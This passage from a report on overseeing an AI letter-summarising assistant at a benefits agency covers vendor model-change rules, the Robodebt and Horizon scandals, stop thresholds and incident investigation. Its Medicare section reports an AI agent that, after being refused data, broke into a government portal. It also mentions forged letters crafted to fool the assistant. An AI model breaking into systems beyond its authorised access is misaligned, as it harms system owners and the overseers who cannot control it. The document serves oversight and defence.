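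| An administrator switches on a feature or a developer adds a permission | The IT office | The list of connections, then the hazard analysis and tests for any new route |
| Caseworkers find a new use | Caseworkers and their supervisors | The high-impact classification, and the tests if the use affects payments or eligibility |
| Another office changes a connected system | That office | The tests of every route through that system |

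The last row is easy to forget because the assistant stays the same. For example, the forged letter becomes more dangerous if the payments office drops the two-day wait before a change of bank account.

All these notices should go to one person, such as the full-time deputy who runs the deployment for the deputy head. That person decides what to repeat and logs the changes that need no test. Small changes can add up, so the agency should also repeat the whole review on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year.

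### What FedRAMP requires when a service changes

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts a vendor's changes into types, each with its own notice period. The rules cover Classes B to D. Existing services on the Rev5 route have a grace period until June 1, 2027.

| Type of change | Example | When the vendor must tell agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches | Never |
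| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal data | 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, and twice afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | The vendor needs a new assessment |

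In an emergency, a vendor can make even a transformative change first and send the notices later.

The second row, adaptive changes, matters most for AI. FedRAMP's example is adding a model, and replacing one would probably count too. The benefits agency receives 20,000 letters a week, so a new model could process 40,000 before the notice was due. The notice has to include the reason for the change, its effect on customers and an analysis of its business or security impact, but it doesn't have to include error rates.

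FedRAMP chose this approach deliberately. *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, an earlier draft, states that an authorization includes the authority to make most changes in customers' interests without asking first. *Significant Change Notifications*, a previous version of the rules for 20x, states that authorizing officials should take that risk into account when they sign. Requiring approval for each change would be worse for ordinary software, since a vendor with dozens of agency customers would have to wait for all of them before improving anything. But an official who signs an ATO for an AI service is also accepting models that the vendor has not built yet.

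Agencies have few firm duties in return. Vendors must send a quarterly report. Davis Wright Tremaine says it lists transformative changes, accepted vulnerabilities, incidents and any lessons from them. FedRAMP recommends that agencies appoint a senior information security official to read these reports and attend the vendor's quarterly reviews. An agency must tell FedRAMP if something in them would probably lead the authorizing official to withdraw the ATO.

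A security official should receive the list of vulnerabilities, but may not ask whether the new model still understands a letter about a job at a bakery. The benefits agency should therefore make sure that the person who runs the deployment also gets every notice. It can also ask the vendor for advance warning of new models and the option to stay on the old one for 30 days. The agency's lawyers should check whether a contract clause requiring this would break FedRAMP's limit on demanding extra information.

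### Comparing the old model with the new one

Thirty days is enough for a useful test if the agency runs both models on the same letters. Suppose staff put 3,000 old letters through each, and the two models extract different facts from 120 of them. Staff need to read only those 120, which takes ten hours at five minutes each. If the new model is wrong on 50 of them and the old one on a different 30, the new model makes 20 more errors per 3,000 letters, or about 130 more a week.

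This test misses letters that both models get wrong in the same way, but the change did not cause those errors. It works best for facts such as dates and account numbers, because two good summaries can be worded differently. The agency would also have to repeat its attempts to fool the assistant, since a forged letter that failed against the old model may work against the new one.

### Robodebt and the question nobody asked

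Tests will not catch everything, so the agency also depends on people who notice problems after launch. Lawyers, tribunals and the public warned for years about Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered welfare debts by averaging people's incomes.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The government compared that average with the zero income the person had correctly reported while on benefits, and asked them to disprove the difference. If they could not, it demanded some of the benefits back.

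The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy, while the Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and devised the scheme. In November 2014, DSS received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt found no evidence that DSS had passed this advice to DHS at the time. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

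A shared file of legal advice might not have prevented the scheme, because DHS soon knew about the problem. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing on the proposal. The royal commission found that the briefing acknowledged that averaging would need a change in the law and would probably get people's fortnightly income wrong.

In March, Morrison submitted the proposal to a cabinet committee, along with 50 others from his portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. Officials expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

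The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of the omission. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials while the departments were preparing the proposal. Morrison had told the royal commission that he understood averaging to be an established practice. The royal commission rejected that evidence, but the anti-corruption commission concluded that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

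### How Robodebt survived its critics

By the end of 2016, the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism. DHS paused it in January 2017, and the Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints about government, began investigating. That month, a DHS lawyer told a superior that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

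DSS sent the Ombudsman its 2014 advice together with newer, more favorable advice, and said that the scheme had changed in between. The royal commission found that this was false. It also found that DSS had withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the scheme had not changed. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and DHS resumed it.

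Meanwhile, DHS was losing cases at the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled several times that an average alone could not prove a debt. DHS neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal could have led to a public ruling. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, each loss settled only one person's debt.

DHS also avoided a ruling in the Federal Court, by recalculating one woman's debt from her actual income after she brought a test case. The government kept the scheme going for eight months after it received advice that averaging was unlawful, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). A former DHS manager testified that the department still considered averaging valid at the time. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser in court, advised against averaging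 in September 2019, and the government wound the scheme back that November.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

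Better coordination would have helped in November 2014, when the advice stayed in one department. It would have helped much less in 2015 and 2017, because officials were misleading the people meant to check the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offense. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

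Guarding against this requires checks that do not rely on the program's own account. An investigator can ask the lawyers directly what they advised and what question they were answering. The benefits agency could send every appeal it loses to its internal auditors as well as to the benefits division. If it lost ten appeals over wrong summaries, the auditors would see all ten and have no reason to treat them as unrelated mistakes.

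### Horizon and the evidence that stayed with the supplier

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, who had to make up any shortfall they were responsible for. The Post Office generally treated the shortfalls Horizon showed as real, but faults in the software had created some of them.

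Fujitsu's support staff recorded the faults they found in an error log. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told the public inquiry in January 2024 that Horizon had contained bugs from the start and that both Fujitsu and the Post Office had known. In 2010, staff from both companies met to discuss a fault that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Notes from the meeting record a concern that telling the branches could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

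In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Its lawyers often offered to drop a theft charge if the subpostmaster admitted false accounting and repaid the money. Courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's log. Helpline staff told some subpostmasters that nobody else had the same problem. Across the UK, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them in Post Office prosecutions.

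Courts that saw one case at a time could not see the pattern. But the Post Office's lawyers received a clear warning in July 2013, when the barrister Simon Clarke advised that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in court without disclosing faults he knew about. People who had already been convicted did not see this advice until 2020. Clarke also wrote in 2013 that he had heard of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

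In 2019, the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. It also found that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and leaves detailed questions of responsibility to later volumes. But Williams did find that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version could make errors. The company had maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

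In 2010 Fujitsu and the Post Office both knew about a serious fault, but the subpostmasters and the courts did not. An error log shared between the two companies would have improved their coordination without informing the subpostmasters or the courts. If the benefits agency accuses a claimant of fraud partly because of the assistant's summary, it should give the claimant the original letter, the summary and a list of the assistant's known errors. The fraud unit should not decide alone what is relevant, because it wants to win the case.

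### How a warning about Medicare took three months

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how a warning can be slow to arrive even when the sender wants to pass it on. No one in the government had approved the AI agent that caused the breach. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program.

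Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
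| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to about September 19 | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security weaknesses. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff first saw it during a daily check on Friday afternoon. They started to verify the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard about it only after nine days.

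OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that it would have been better to contact government officials directly, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The inbox would have been the right place to report an ordinary software flaw, but this email also reported that a company's AI had broken into a government system. The team that checks the inbox had no obvious reason to treat it differently from other tips.

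The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy "minor", but the government called the disclosure inadequate. OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The government asked officials to review several matters, including reporting requirements and escalation pathways, and accepted all 18 of their recommendations in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create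 a regulator. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether anyone deliberately delayed the warning.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of its August 12 record, the government would have learned of the breach about 26 days sooner. Finding the breach faster could have cut the delay by up to 54 days. White says OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately and has a system for intervening when its agents are capable of unauthorized actions.

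The nine days inside the government are the part an agency can shorten by itself. The benefits agency could have its security team phone the person who runs the deployment about any message that mentions AI, before the team has verified it. Some of those calls will be false alarms, but each will take only a few minutes.

### Signals and thresholds

*Stop authority* is the power to suspend or restrict a system in use without first getting other offices' consent. At the benefits agency the deputy head holds it, but the deputy head is not always available, so the agency also needs a named duty officer who can use it at any hour. The duty officer needs written instructions, because few people will switch off a popular tool on suspicion alone.

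| Signal | Threshold | What the duty officer switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants report missing payments after a change of bank account | 8 reports in a week | Proposals to change accounts |
| The fraud software holds payments because of the assistant's summaries | 50 in a day | Further holds, until a person has checked them |
| The vendor replaces the model without notice | Any | Account proposals and summaries, until the new model passes the tests |
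| Someone outside the agency may be controlling the assistant | Any credible report | All the assistant's access |

A threshold has to separate real problems from chance variation. Suppose the agency normally averages four reports of missing payments a week, and the reports arrive independently, so the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. A threshold of eight would then cause a false alarm in about 5% of normal weeks, and a threshold of ten in about 0.8%.

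| Threshold | False alarms in normal times | Average wait for an alarm if reports double |
|---|---|---|
| 8 reports a week | One every 20 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 10 reports a week | One every 2.4 years | About 3.5 weeks |

The lower threshold is better if a false alarm does little harm, as when the agency stops only account proposals. Complaints are also slow to arrive, because claimants may not notice a theft until the next payday. The agency could add a faster signal, such as three unrelated claimants switching to the same new account in a week.

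A caseworker who sees something alarming should be able to call the duty officer directly, without waiting for a number to cross a threshold, because the first sign of a new problem may be something nobody is counting. In Nextgov, Arthur Sidney describes someone starting to suspect that staff are using a tool outside the assumptions behind its approval. A threshold on missing payments would not detect such use.

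### Rehearsing the stop

After the assistant is switched off, its summaries stay in the case files, where the fraud unit's software can still read them, and its last proposals stay in the caseworkers' queue. The duty officer therefore has to freeze that queue and tell the fraud unit to ignore recent summaries. These steps are easy to leave out of a written plan, and a rehearsal is likely to show that they are missing.

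The agency could rehearse a shutdown twice a year on an ordinary working day. The duty officer switches off the assistant, and staff work without it for several hours while someone times each step. The person running the rehearsal can also send a made-up warning to the agency's public inbox at 2:42 a.m. and see when it reaches the deputy head.

Services Australia had reason to practice responding to cyber incidents before the Medicare breach. In 2024, national auditors found its arrangements for managing such incidents "partly effective" and the agency poorly placed to keep services running or recover after a major one, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to all ten recommendations. The Medicare breach did not take down a major service, so it did not test whether Services Australia had improved.

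### The harm of a wrongful stop

Stopping a tool that is working can hurt the people it serves. Without the assistant, each letter would take caseworkers five more minutes, which adds up to about 1,670 hours a week. If overtime could supply only 500 of those hours and each letter took 15 minutes by hand, about 4,700 letters would be waiting by the end of the first week. A few would be from people who can't pay their rent until someone reads their letters.

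Stopping one function creates much less extra work than stopping the whole system. If 400 letters a week are requests for a new bank account, handling only those by hand takes about 33 extra hours a week, less than one full-time job. The duty officer should therefore be able to switch off each function separately and should usually start with the suspect one. If an intruder may have taken over the assistant, a full stop is safer, because nobody can be sure which functions the intruder can use.

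The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organizations to accept brief outages of internet services more often so that they can fix weaknesses quickly. This advice suits a statistics portal, whose users can come back the next day. For benefit payments, the agency should first sort the waiting letters so that staff read the urgent ones the same day.

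An attacker who knew the stop procedure's threshold could slow the agency down by filing eight false reports. Frequent false alarms may also lead the duty officer to start ignoring alarms. Keeping the exact thresholds confidential and reviewing them after every false alarm would help with both problems.

The duty officer needs protection as well. If the agency punishes someone for a reasonable stop that proved unnecessary, the next officer will wait too long. The agency can judge the decision by what the officer knew at the time. But the officer should not be able to keep a tool off indefinitely. The deputy head could have two working days to confirm the stop or end it, and would give written reasons either way.

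Robodebt shows the danger of restarting a system too easily. DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 and worked on problems with its rollout. But the main question was whether averaging was lawful, and the Ombudsman answered it without seeing all the relevant material. Before the benefits agency restarts the assistant, someone outside the benefits division should record why it stopped and check the evidence that the cause is gone.

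### Investigating together

If the forged letter gets through, the payments office, the benefits division and the vendor could each investigate and find that their own part had worked. That would repeat the mistake of approving each part separately, so the agency should run one investigation with people from all three.

The team should save the logs, the letter, the summary, the proposal and the settings in use that day before anyone makes repairs. It can then put every event on one timeline, including warnings that arrived before the theft and who received them. For this to work, the agency has to label the assistant's writing from the beginning. Investigators at Veterans Affairs, for example, could not trace which notes AI had written.

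The deputy head approved the launch, so he or she should not lead the investigation. The agency's internal auditors or its inspector general could lead it instead, with the power to get original documents directly from every office. They should report to the agency head rather than the deputy head.

People will speak more freely about honest mistakes if they do not expect to be punished. Australia is considering similar protections for companies that report AI incidents, modeled on existing limits on how the government may use what a company tells it about a cyberattack. Protection from punishment should not cover anyone who destroyed records or lied to an investigator. If the team finds signs of either, it should pass them to a separate disciplinary or criminal inquiry and continue working out how the money left the agency.
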